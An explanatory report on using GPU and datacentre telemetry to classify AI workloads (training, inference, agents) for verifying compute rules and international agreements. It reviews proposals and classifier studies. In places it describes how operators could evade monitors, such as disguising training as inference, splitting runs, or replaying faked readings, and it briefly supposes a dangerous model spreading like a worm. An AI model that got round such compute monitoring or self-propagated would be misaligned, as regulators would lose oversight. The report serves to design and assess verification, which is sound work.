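# Can chip telemetry tell what kind of AI workload is running?

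## What training, services and agents do on a chip, and what can be measured

Chip telemetry means readings of a processor's physical or operating state: its power draw, temperature, memory use, and data traffic in and out. It does not show the content the processor works on. Data center operators already collect these readings to bill customers and keep machines working. Under many proposals for governing AI, an outside party, the verifier, would also use the readings to check what an operator's chips are doing without reading the data on them. These chips are mostly GPUs, which developers use to train and run most large AI models.

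A verifier might want to know how much computation ran, what type it was, or what it was for, and discussions often confuse these questions. Knowing the amount does not settle the type, because the same chips, busy for the same month, could carry out one large training run, several small ones, or the daily work of a finished model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) calls estimating the amount "compute accounting" and sorting work by type "workload classification". It judges both feasible, at least for very large jobs, from information that cloud companies mostly hold already. It considers finer detail, such as which data went into training, out of reach unless the customer exposes code or data, though protected hardware might one day let customers prove such things without exposing them. Purpose is even harder to determine, because translating a contract takes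 the same arithmetic whether the customer is the firm that wrote it or someone who stole it.

### One training step

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine its output. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide from the AI company Hugging Face, divides each training step into three parts. The forward pass runs a batch of examples through the model. The backward pass calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error; these values are called gradients. The optimizer update uses the gradients to write new values to the weights.

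The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of an online textbook by researchers then at Google DeepMind, gives the derivation. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in the forward pass each token takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Going backward, the chip computes two matrix products at each layer where the forward pass computed one. One product gives the gradients for the layer's own weights, and the other gives the gradients for the layer's inputs, which the layer before it needs. That makes four operations, and six for both passes together. Inference, which runs a model with fixed weights to produce outputs, needs only the first two. (The count leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates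 tokens to one another, whose cost dominates only in very long texts.)

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this ratio as a physical constraint on disguising training, because the backward pass requires extra arithmetic, which unavoidably takes energy. But a verifier who knows only the total arithmetic a chip performed cannot tell training on a million tokens from inference on three million.

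The optimizer update does little arithmetic but moves a lot of data. Training has to store 18 bytes per weight, according to lecture slides by Deepak Narayanan: 2 for the weight itself, 4 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy and the optimizer's running averages. For Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion weights, this is 6,120 gigabytes, nine times the size of the weights alone. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, expect this phase to be limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory. The arithmetic units then have less to do, and power dips briefly. Inference involves neither the backward pass nor the update.

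No single chip can hold a training state of that size, so large models train on many GPUs at once. Usually, each group of GPUs processes its own share of the batch, and the groups combine their gradients at the end of the step so that every copy of the model receives the same update. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes the resulting cycle, which repeats about once a second, with high power while the chips compute and lower power while they exchange gradients. The period varies because every step has to wait for the slowest GPU.

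A short recording may capture only part of this cycle. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) counts a five-second recording as training only if it contains at least one complete optimizer step, and excludes recordings with only part of a step from its detection rates. That rule is sensible for an experiment, but a verifier in the field cannot discard those recordings, and a job that adds up gradients over many passes before each update will produce many of them.

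### One inference request

When someone sends text to a language model, the chip first processes all the input tokens together (prefill), then produces the answer one token at a time (decode). *GAUSS* (Bharadwaj, Mallick and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report on simulating language model services, explains why the two phases load the hardware so differently. Prefill does a lot of arithmetic for each weight the chip fetches from memory, so the speed of the arithmetic units limits it. Each decode step reads all the weights again to produce a single token, so memory bandwidth limits it and much of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle.

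One can put numbers on this. Lau, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerfBench*, give the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic for one layer of a model. If the layer's weights form a matrix of m by d numbers at two bytes each, and the chip processes L tokens together, then

operations per byte = 2mdL / [2(md + dL + mL)]

The three terms in the lower bracket are the weights, the inputs and the outputs. On an NVIDIA H100, a common data center GPU, the bottleneck is memory below 295 operations per byte and arithmetic above that. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, the formula gives about 800 operations per byte for a prefill of 1,000 tokens and about 1 for a single decode step.

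To produce the next token, the model needs intermediate results for every earlier token. The server stores these in the KV cache (for "keys" and "values") so that the chip does not have to compute them again. The cache grows with the length of the text. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate that for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, whose weights take 16 gigabytes, the cache for a single text would take about half a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and 17.2 gigabytes at 128,000. High memory use alone is therefore not evidence of training. Readings of memory used will not always show the cache growing, because common serving programs such as vLLM reserve most of a GPU's memory when they start.

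Reading every weight to produce one token is wasteful, so servers batch many requests together and read the weights once for all of them. With 32 requests in the batch, the formula above gives about 32 operations per byte instead of 1. Batching doesn't save cache reads in the same way, because each request has its own cache. Early systems formed a batch and waited until its longest answer had finished. Continuous batching, now the standard method, lets a finished request leave and a waiting one join after every token step. Many servers also cut long prefills into chunks and run each chunk alongside a decode step, as Bharadwaj and colleagues describe. As a result, prefill and decode, which look distinct in a single request, overlap nearly all the time on a busy chip.

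Training repeats the same cycle, which gives a rhythm to look for in telemetry, but in inference with continuous batching the mix of requests changes at every step. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that inference has no characteristic frequency, and they simulate its power as noise spread over a broad band of frequencies. They base this conclusion on how serving software schedules work, but they chose the size of the fluctuations themselves, so the simulated traces are not evidence of what a real service's power draw looks like.

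### Bounded services and agent loops

The idea of a bounded service comes from K. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each performing a defined task with bounded resources in bounded time. The report contrasts this with a single agent that pursues long-run goals. To translate a document, for example, a service receives the text and an instruction, the GPU runs one prefill and one long decode, and the task ends when the service returns the translation.

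*Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) studies ReAct agents, which repeat a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex follow this pattern. To fix a software bug, for example, the model receives the bug report, reasons about where the fault might be, and calls a tool to search the code. A program outside the model runs the search and appends the result to the history. The model receives the longer history and calls a tool to open a file. In later rounds it edits the file, runs the tests, finds that one fails, and tries again. The loop normally ends when the model produces a response that calls no tool. Yuan and colleagues call one round of tool calls and results a turn, which may include launching another agent to handle part of the job.

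In the recorded sessions that Lau and colleagues used, the median coding session had 85 turns, each with about 10,000 input tokens and only 32 output tokens. A single chatbot exchange had a median of 187 input tokens and 299 output tokens. Lau and colleagues describe coding agents as dominated by prefill, but Yuan and colleagues found that decode took most of the agents' GPU time. The cache is probably the main reason for the difference. Nearly all of each turn's input is history that the chip has already processed. If the server has kept the KV cache, only the new tokens need a prefill, which *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) calls an "append prefill". If the server has discarded the cache to make room for other users, the chip has to process the whole history again. The same agent doing the same task can therefore load the hardware differently depending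 on a setting that the operator controls.

Only the model itself runs on the GPU. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) says that the CPU, the ordinary processor in the same or another machine, routes requests, retrieves documents, builds prompts, runs tools and checks the results. The CPU also converts text into tokens, according to Adiletta, Ji and colleagues' *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026). In the software-repair tasks that Luo, Li and colleagues ran for *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), 47% of tool calls were shell commands, 25% file reads, 12% text searches and 7% edits, none of which needs a GPU. The CPU work can take longer than the model does. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) reports a case in which document retrieval took up to 89% of the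 total running time.

The tools can also run far from the GPU. A coding agent often runs on a programmer's laptop and sends each turn over the internet to a model in a data center, and a web search involves other machines. The GPU receives each turn as another inference request.

An agent that fixes one bug within a time limit and then stops fits Drexler's description of a service quite well, even though it works in a loop. Working in a loop with tools and having set limits are separate properties, and a system can have both. It seems plausible that looping leaves some physical trace, since it determines when requests arrive and how they grow. A limit only sets when the work must end, so I would expect it to leave no trace until the system reaches it.

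### Where a verifier can measure

The table lists the places to take a reading, starting inside the chip and moving outward.

| Place | Sampling rate | What the reading covers | Who controls the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance counters in the GPU | Per kernel (one small GPU program), not per second | Instructions executed, memory traffic | The operator, through the chip vendor's tools |
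| NVML counters | 1 Hz in Rahman and Tajdari; 10 Hz for energy in Luo and colleagues | Utilization, memory, power, temperature, clock speeds, data over the link to the CPU | The operator's software, unless hardware protects it |
| Current probe on the supply cable | 10 MHz in Gargiulo and Kulp | Fluctuations in the current that one GPU draws | The verifier |
| Network traffic | No standard rate | Volume, timing, source and destination of data | Usually the operator, who runs the switches and network cards |
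| Facility power meter | 2 Hz or faster in Kimpson and colleagues | Total power of everything behind the meter | The verifier |

Performance counters offer the most detail but, with the usual tool, add the most overhead. NVIDIA's profiler Nsight Compute runs each kernel several times and collects different measurements on each pass, according to *KEET* (2026), a paper on explaining the performance of GPU programs. Rahman and Tajdari put the overhead for one monitoring scheme built on Nsight Compute at 1,200 to 5,300%, which would make a one-hour job last between 13 and 54 hours. Much of that overhead presumably comes from the repeated passes, so reading the counters a different way might add far less.

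NVML is NVIDIA's standard management software, and reading its counters once a second does not measurably slow the chip. Whether the readings can be trusted depends on who might falsify them. A customer who rents GPUs cannot easily alter what the cloud company reads from its own machines, but Gargiulo and Kulp note that an operator who owns the machines could invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work. To guard against such an operator, Rahman and Tajdari's method assumes a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature built into or attached to the chip that lets others verify or limit the chip's use. The mechanism would have to stop the operator from switching off the counters, changing their values, or sending false ones to the verifier.

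A current probe avoids that problem because it sits outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp used a coil around the power cable that picks up the magnetic field of a changing current. It does not respond to steady current or to changes slower than about 34 cycles per second, so unlike NVML, it cannot measure a GPU's average power draw, but it records millions of samples a second. The verifier needs physical access to install the probe, probably a continuing presence on site, and a way to ensure that nobody tampers with it.

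For agents, readings from the rest of the server are also relevant, because much of the agent loop runs there. Luo and colleagues read the energy use of the CPU and its memory ten times a second from Intel's built-in counters, and the power of the whole server once a second from its management controller. These readings also come from the operator's equipment.

Network traffic shows which machines work together. Heim and colleagues expect large-scale training to produce characteristic communication patterns inside a cluster and little exchange with the internet, whereas a public service has to receive requests and send answers over it. Cloud companies already record the bandwidth used between their machines, and *EROICA* (2025), a paper on troubleshooting large training jobs, notes that network cards themselves count packets and bytes.

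The facility meter is the easiest instrument to keep out of the operator's control, since a verifier can clamp it onto an incoming power cable. It also gives the least detail, because it measures every job in the building together, along with cooling and other overhead, and the power supplies between the chips and the meter smooth out fast changes. Kimpson and colleagues need a meter that averages over no more than half a second, because a longer average would blur a cycle that lasts about one second.

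### How to score a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each recording to a category, here usually "training" or "not training". Accuracy is the share of all recordings it labels correctly. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of training recordings it labels as training. The false-positive rate is the share of other recordings it wrongly labels as training.

Accuracy can be very misleading when training is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 GPUs are training, and a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3%. It detects 9 of the 10 but also flags about 30 GPUs that are not training, so more than three quarters of its alarms are false. Its accuracy is about 97%, yet a program that always answered "not training" would be 99% accurate without detecting any training. Experiments usually have a very different mix of workloads. Training made up 867 of Rahman and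 Tajdari's 1,404 runs, so an accuracy figure from that collection will not apply to a facility that mostly runs inference.

The operator of a classifier can trade false alarms against missed detections by changing the confidence threshold for raising an alarm. A regulator looking for secret training might accept many false alarms, while a cloud company would not want to wrongly accuse its customers. The number of false alarms also depends on the length of each recording. A continuous monitor that tests a new five-minute recording all day runs 288 tests, so a 1% false-positive rate would produce about three false alarms a day from a single meter. Heim and colleagues suggest that a 5% error rate may be too high in practice, given the possible consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

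## What governance proposals need the hardware to reveal

The rule a verifier is checking determines what it has to detect and how many errors it can accept. Most proposals so far concern rules that limit large training runs or require them to be reported. To check these rules, a verifier needs the hardware to reveal training. The proposals cover only briefly what a finished model does.

### Laws that count training operations

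In October 2023, US Executive Order 14110 required AI companies to notify the government of plans to train any model with more than 10^26 operations. Companies also had to outline how they would reduce the model's hazards and disclose the results of safety testing, although the order never specified which tests to run (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

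Heim and colleagues, writing while the order was in force, estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s running at 34% of their peak speed for 90 days to reach 10^26 operations. That looks a little high, since the H100's peak of about 10^15 operations per second gives a figure nearer 38,000. Either way, only a handful of customers at any cloud company could use that many chips, so the company can ignore nearly everyone else.

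One threshold in force in 2026, the European Union's, is ten times lower. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is treated as posing systemic risk unless shown otherwise (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Its developer must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The threshold covers more models each year because it is fixed, while the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months.

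Both thresholds count training only. A company could use 10^26 operations to answer customers' questions without crossing either. To check a developer's figures, a regulator therefore has to separate training from the chips' other work and identify which training jobs belong to the same model. Ansari cites a calculation by the research organization RAND that the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could in theory pass as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each.

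No regulator currently does this checking. Ansari writes that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own reports, and that none has set up an independent technical way to verify the numbers. The thresholds also miss some ways of making a system more capable, such as letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers, which adds inference but no training.

### Finding a large training run

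In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) works out how inspectors could find a training run that a company or government wants to hide. The rules they enforce could concern the amount of computation, the training data, the training method or the finished model's test scores. They have to establish whether a given chip took part in a large run that broke the rules.

This scheme relies on the model's weights rather than telemetry. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip, copies the part of memory that holds the weights, and stores a hash of it, a short code that in practice only that exact data could produce. The developer keeps a record of the data, settings and intermediate weights of each run. Later, the inspector picks chips at random, examines them for tampering and reads the stored hashes. The developer then has to supply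 a training record that accounts for each hash, and the two sides check, on computers they both trust, that the training described would have produced those weights.

Inspectors would not need to visit every chip. Take a run of about 10^25 operations, the size of the EU threshold, spread over a year to keep it inconspicuous. Shavit calculates that it would occupy about 314 H100s. Suppose the operator owns 100,000 of them, and each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so that 95% of chips have saved one within any 30-day inspection period. A randomly chosen chip then holds incriminating evidence with a probability of 0.00314 × 0.95, or about 0.3%. For a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip, the number of inspections over the year is

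n = ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − 0.00314 × 0.95) ≈ 771

The number grows in proportion to the operator's stock of chips. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors would be enough for a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency employed 280 inspectors in 2021.

The weak point is deciding which chips must save snapshots. Data center GPUs also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit sees "no straightforward way" to determine whether a chip is training a neural network or doing an unrelated job that the rules exempt. Until someone finds one, owners must be able to exempt some of their chips, and the guarantee covers only the rest. Inference is less of a problem, because firmware can save a running model's weights too. A telemetry classifier could help by screening the exempted chips for signs of training.

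Heim and colleagues, with the reporting duty in mind, would have cloud companies do the detection. They sort AI work into four categories: design, in which researchers try out ideas; training; enhancement, which refines a trained model with less data; and deployment. They expected a frontier training run in 2024 to be recognizable by its distinctive network traffic, its size (tens of thousands of chips), and how steadily it kept those chips busy.

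In the proposed process, the cloud company first lists which of its hardware could train a frontier model efficiently. It runs known jobs on that hardware, records the readings and uses them to set thresholds or build a classifier. It then verifies the identity of any customer who wants the hardware, asks what it is for, and compares the answer with the classifier's output. If the two don't match, or the classifier's result is uncertain, staff investigate. Because the classifier's output is never the only basis for a decision, its errors matter less.

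Heim and colleagues had little evidence that such a classifier would work when they wrote. They cite one that reached 95% accuracy on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, a collection of readings from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. By their description, it distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures, which is a different task from telling training and inference apart. Ansari cites the same result as 95% accuracy in identifying AI training, which goes further than that description supports. Heim and colleagues also warn that researchers in this field mostly ran the labeled jobs themselves, on a few hardware configurations, and that real customers' jobs vary much more.

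A customer can also disguise the work. Heim and colleagues think customers could alter their jobs to make readings of power or chip utilization misleading, though this would probably reduce performance. They compare this to "structuring" in banking, where someone splits a large transaction into small ones to stay below the amount that banks must report.

### Two ways to recognize permitted work

The cost of disguising a workload matters less when the operator is a government. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how countries such as the United States and China could check that each other's known data centers are not doing a large training run. They assume that each side might spend heavily to cheat and that neither wants to show the other its code. They describe two ways to use power draw, network traffic and similar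 readings.

In the first approach, the verifying country runs many kinds of permitted and prohibited work on its own chips, trains a classifier on the labeled readings, and applies it to readings from the other country's data centers. Scher and Thiergart warn that the other country may use different models, software or even chips, so its readings may not resemble any of the examples. They also warn that it can shape its readings on purpose. Suppose training uses 40% of a chip's capacity on average and inference uses 20%. An operator who slowed training to match inference would need twice as many chips or twice as much time, and a determined government might accept that.

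In the second approach, inspectors get temporary access to the code and confirm that the chips are running a permitted job, such as inference with a particular model on a cluster of 128 H100s. They record the chips' readings while the job runs, and these readings become its signature. After the inspectors leave, the verifier only checks that new readings stay close to a recorded signature. If they drift too far, the inspectors return to look at the code again.

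The second approach is easier for the verifier, who does not have to foresee every form that secret training might take. Anything unfamiliar counts as suspicious, so a cheater has to hide within a narrow range of readings from the same machines. But harmless changes also look suspicious. Every new type of job needs another inspection, which could become a heavy burden for a company that often updates its models and serving software. The inspectors must also be sure that the code they saw was the code that ran.

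Scher and Thiergart rate the signature approach as highly feasible within two years, but they say it is unclear how consistent a job's signature will be over time. Their optimism is based on earlier classification studies in which no one was trying to cheat. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tests a form of the approach on an NVIDIA H200, with training hidden inside workloads declared as inference.

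Signatures probably do not depend much on the data a model processes. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a model answering questions about sports would look very similar to the same model answering questions about cybersecurity. They consider this an advantage because inspectors can record the signature on harmless inputs and the operator can later use the model on secret ones. But an agent that repairs software and an agent that attacks it could also have nearly the same signature if they run the same model in the same kind of loop.

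Because readings can be faked, Scher and Thiergart consider a method that needs no classifier more promising. The operator would divide its chips into groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. For Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights, they calculate that ordinary training would require each group to send and receive about 810 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. Inference would need only about 85 kilobytes per second, because just tokens go in and out. They arrive at a cap of one megabit per second, which would slow training by about a hundredfold even with methods that communicate 10,000 times less.

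The cap might prevent honest operators from generating images or video. It could also fail if training changes. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers might come to use most of their training computation to generate data with an existing model. That work is inference, which a slow connection would hardly affect.

### Accounting for every chip

A slow connection shows what chips cannot be doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, want operators to account for what the chips are doing as well. Operators would declare all large-scale work, meaning work that occupies thousands of chips for months, including the models, data and code involved. Verifiers would check four things:

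- The declared work really happened as described.
- The declared work follows the rules.
- Known data centers are not doing other large-scale work on the side.
- No large data centers are hidden.

This allows many more kinds of rules. One of their examples is a requirement to test a model for dangerous capabilities before deploying it widely. To enforce that, the verifier has to know which model a chip is running, not just that it is running inference. The framework gets this from the declarations, which the operator would submit through secure computers that release only the result of a compliance check.

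Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways, or "layers", to verify the declarations. One uses security features inside the AI chips, another uses devices that intercept data passing between chips, and a third uses sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Once fully developed, each layer should be able to verify compliance on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

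The sensor layer is the closest to what this report calls telemetry. The verifier first reruns random pieces of the declared work on trusted chips to see whether the results match. It then compares the sensor readings with what the declared work should have required, so it does not need to recognize training from scratch. Suppose an operator declares an inference service that needs 60% of its chips' time and secretly trains a model in the rest. The service would look slower than it should be, the chips would draw more power than the service needs, or the detailed pattern of the readings would be wrong. To spot this, the verifier needs a good estimate of how efficiently honest work runs, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

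This method works only for large violations. Baker and colleagues consider the sensors unlikely to detect small deployments, which could fall within the margin of error. Agents might therefore go undetected, since even a few hundred might use a very small part of a data center. Rerunning an agent's declared work is also harder than rerunning a translation service's, because the verifier would need a record of everything the agent's tools returned.

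*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors (2026)* addresses two of the four tasks, confirming declared work and ruling out undeclared work, by monitoring the link between a data center's clusters and the outside world. It explicitly excludes the question of which workloads the rules should allow. Engineers in this field commonly look for ways to confirm a description of the work and leave others to decide which descriptions are acceptable.

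### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's 2026 paper sorts 20 hardware-related mechanisms into seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. (*How to Catch a GPU (2026)* is another recent taxonomy, written for international agreements.) Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means prototypes or working systems exist, and "near-term" means the remaining work is engineering. "Requires R&D" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means nobody has a clear plan for building it. The table gives the ratings most relevant to detecting what chips are doing.

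| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Currently deployable | Each company sees only its own customers, and privately owned chips are not covered |
| Workload classification | Currently deployable with cooperative customers; near-term against evasion | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI | Power alone does not separate AI training from other heavy computing |
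| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | It takes a lot of labor and cannot be continuous |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | No working prototype exists |
| Proof of how a model was trained, as in Shavit's scheme | Requires R&D | Secure and efficient protocols do not exist yet |
| Cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative | No prototype exists |

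The mechanisms that are ready now mostly suit a regulator dealing with companies in its own country. A treaty between rivals would depend more on the least mature mechanisms, which are counting operations on the chip, proving how a model was trained, and building hardware that blocks forbidden work. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which pair each AI chip with a sealed processor that monitors it, are also in the "requires R&D" group.

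The top rating for workload classification seems generous, since it rests partly on the 95% figure from the MIT data. But it is consistent with Scher and Thiergart on the main point, that classification is much easier when the operator is not trying to defeat it. Ansari found no published study that measured how often power monitoring would mistake other work for training, and argues that regulators need those error rates before they base decisions on it.

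Ansari also doubts that the line between training and inference will stay useful. Classifiers rely on differences between the two in hardware telemetry, and those differences may shrink as developers combine training and inference. A growing share of a system's abilities may also come from computation after training. Ansari concludes that the governance literature has no comprehensive framework for inference, which includes the running of every AI agent.

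### What people want to verify in 2026

Demand for verification has grown quickly. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The signatories worry that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They write that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to coordinate a slowdown do not exist.

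Responses to the letter propose rules that are not based on the distinction between training and inference. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret pacing as controlling when AI systems above a certain capability level are developed. Capability is a property of the model, and readings of a chip's power or memory use do not measure it directly.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In its example, a company spends 64% on research to make its models more capable, 19% on serving customers, 4% on classifiers that block misuse and 4% on other research, while 7% sits idle. Regulators would then make companies move computing power from capability research to the other categories.

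Capabilities research is harder to check with telemetry than a training threshold is, because it includes inference as well as training, for instance when a company tests a new model or has an agent write and run experiments. If the company's researchers and its customers use the same model, the GPU may be doing the same kind of work for both. An auditor would have to learn who sent each request and why from access records and contracts, because the chip's physical state doesn't reveal it.

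### Whether any proposal asks hardware to detect agents

None of the five main proposals includes agents as a category that hardware should detect. Heim and colleagues' four categories follow the stages of a model's life, and agents fall under deployment, along with chatbots and translation services. Baker and colleagues' example rules concern models, data and code. Scher and Thiergart's example signatures identify a model, its numerical format and the size of the cluster, but not whether the model works in a loop. None of Ansari's 20 mechanisms is for detecting agents.

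Shavit gives one related example, an agreement to limit the development of autonomous cyberweapons. But under that scheme, inspectors would examine how a model was trained and how it scores on tests before anyone deploys it. Shavit notes that once a model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer GPUs, outside the monitoring system.

The closest match is *Visibility into AI Agents (2024)*, which discusses what to do when people run agents on rented hardware without going through a company that supervises them. It suggests that if a cloud company can identify large deployments and tell whether they correspond to agent activity, it may ask the customer to prove that certain measures for making the agents visible to others are in place. The proposal depends on the company being able to recognize agent activity, but the discussion names no hardware signal that would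 make this possible.

Heim and colleagues consider a related case, in which a cloud company wants to shut down a model that is behaving dangerously, for example by spreading like a computer worm. They judge this impossible at present unless the company looks directly at the customer's code or data. A model that spread this way would be an agent, since it would have to act repeatedly, use tools and respond to the results. If they are right, the readings that can probably identify a large training run would not be enough to identify such an agent.

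## Telling training from inference with the chip's own readings

Researchers first sorted jobs by their hardware readings to help run supercomputers more efficiently. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published readings from 3,430 jobs on an MIT cluster so others could compete to classify them. The team had run every job itself, so it knew which of 26 kinds of neural network each one used. Each recording lasted one minute, with about nine readings a second from seven GPU sensors covering utilization, memory, temperature and power. The best classifier identified the right network for 93% of recordings from the middle of a job. It used only 28 numbers per recording, describing how much each sensor varied and how closely each pair of sensors moved together. Its accuracy fell to 82% on recordings from the first minute of a job, possibly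 because loading data looks much the same for every network.

All the labeled jobs were training jobs, so a classifier built from them, like the one that produced Ansari's 95% figure, cannot have learned to tell training from inference.

### Nine counters, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari ran the missing comparison in 2026. They recorded nine NVML counters once a second: how busy the GPU and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor cores and the memory, and the data sent and received over PCIe, the link to the CPU. They tested nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip with 6 gigabytes of memory to the B200, a data center chip with 192 gigabytes. The 1,404 runs took about 117 GPU-hours, or about five minutes each.

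| Category | Runs | What ran |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 867 | 446 ordinary runs, from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion weights, and 421 runs disguised as other work |
| Inference | 352 | 264 runs of language models, 49 of image classifiers, and 39 of other models, such as speech recognition and image generation |
| Other | 185 | 65 scientific computations, 36 runs of cryptocurrency mining, 36 of rendering or video processing, 34 of an idle GPU, and 14 others |

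Rahman and Tajdari cut each recording into 30-second windows, with a new window starting every 15 seconds, and calculated 166 numbers, or features, for each window. Their classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether average power exceeds some level, and the forest combines the trees' results into a probability that the window shows training.

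To test the classifier, they divided the runs into five groups, trained it on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been the test group. They kept all windows from one run in the same group so that the classifier couldn't score well by recognizing a run it was trained on.

The classifier labeled 98.2% of windows correctly, with 98.9% recall and a 3.06% false-positive rate. Its accuracy was 98.15% on shorter, five-second windows.

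Rahman and Tajdari present the 98.2% as a baseline for undisguised work, but 1,396 of the 1,404 runs contributed to it, so it must include nearly all the disguised ones. It also covers mostly familiar programs. They ran each program about nine times on average, and the classifier could be tested on one run of a program after learning from the others. A regulator will meet programs it has never seen. In the test closest to that situation, they left every run of one ordinary program out of training and then classified it. Accuracy averaged 97.6%, so it was only slightly lower for unfamiliar programs, at least within this collection.

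Switching to new hardware lowered accuracy even less. Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, doing this for each model in turn. Accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine models and 99.8% for the B200 (the paper's table gives 99.8%, but its text gives 99.4%). These scores are probably higher than the earlier 98.2%, despite the harder test, because this test excluded disguised runs. The other eight GPUs had also run many of the same programs, so the test covers a new chip doing familiar work. A regulator would still need examples from several GPUs. A classifier trained on just one data center GPU stayed above 90% accuracy on other data center models, but one trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data center hardware.

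Disguises lowered these figures. The classifier's accuracy averaged 95.2% on types of disguise it had not learned from, but it detected only 43% of training under the hardest type, whose designers could inspect an earlier version of the classifier.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* reports a smaller experiment on a single GPU, using power alone. The verifier was given only training runs of Llama language models as examples, and it measured how far each new recording was from them. Training runs of Qwen, a different family of language models, were close to the examples. Inference was further away, as was the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier. Training of BERT, an older type of language model, was near the boundary. Training therefore doesn't have a single power signature, and a monitor built from examples of language model training may not recognize other kinds. That is a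 problem if a rule covers more than language models.

### Which features carry the signal

Most of the 166 features are simple statistics. Rahman and Tajdari calculate 13 for each of the nine counters, such as the average, the maximum and the spread. The rest describe how readings repeat over time, how power relates to utilization, how memory use grows at the start of a job, and how often the GPU switches between busy and idle.

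The version they recommend for deployment first uses every feature to decide whether the work is AI. Absolute levels help here because AI jobs tend to fill the memory and draw a lot of power for long periods. If the work is AI, a second forest decides whether it is training. This forest uses the shape of the readings over time, not their absolute levels, because power draw and memory use depend more on the GPU and the model than on the type of work.

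One level is not enough to identify training. In a separate test, Rahman and Tajdari measured the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic for 286 kinds of non-training work on an H100. In 101 of them, or 35%, the ratio fell within the range for training. Language model prefill matched training almost exactly in some configurations, while decode stayed well outside the range. The formula from Lau and colleagues predicts the match between prefill and training, because a long prefill and a training batch both push many tokens through the same weights at once.

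What one feature indicates can also depend on the others. Logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight and adds them up, reached only 89.8%. The random forest can learn to interpret high variation in power differently depending on whether memory use is flat or growing.

It is less clear what pattern over time the classifier detects. According to Kimpson and colleagues, training repeats a cycle about once a second. Following a cycle takes at least two readings per repetition, so one reading a second is too slow. The cycle could still show up as scatter, since successive readings would fall at different points in it, but NVIDIA's software may average out some of that scatter. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), a paper on an external power meter, GPU makers' software typically returns averaged power, and NVIDIA added instantaneous readings only in May 2023.

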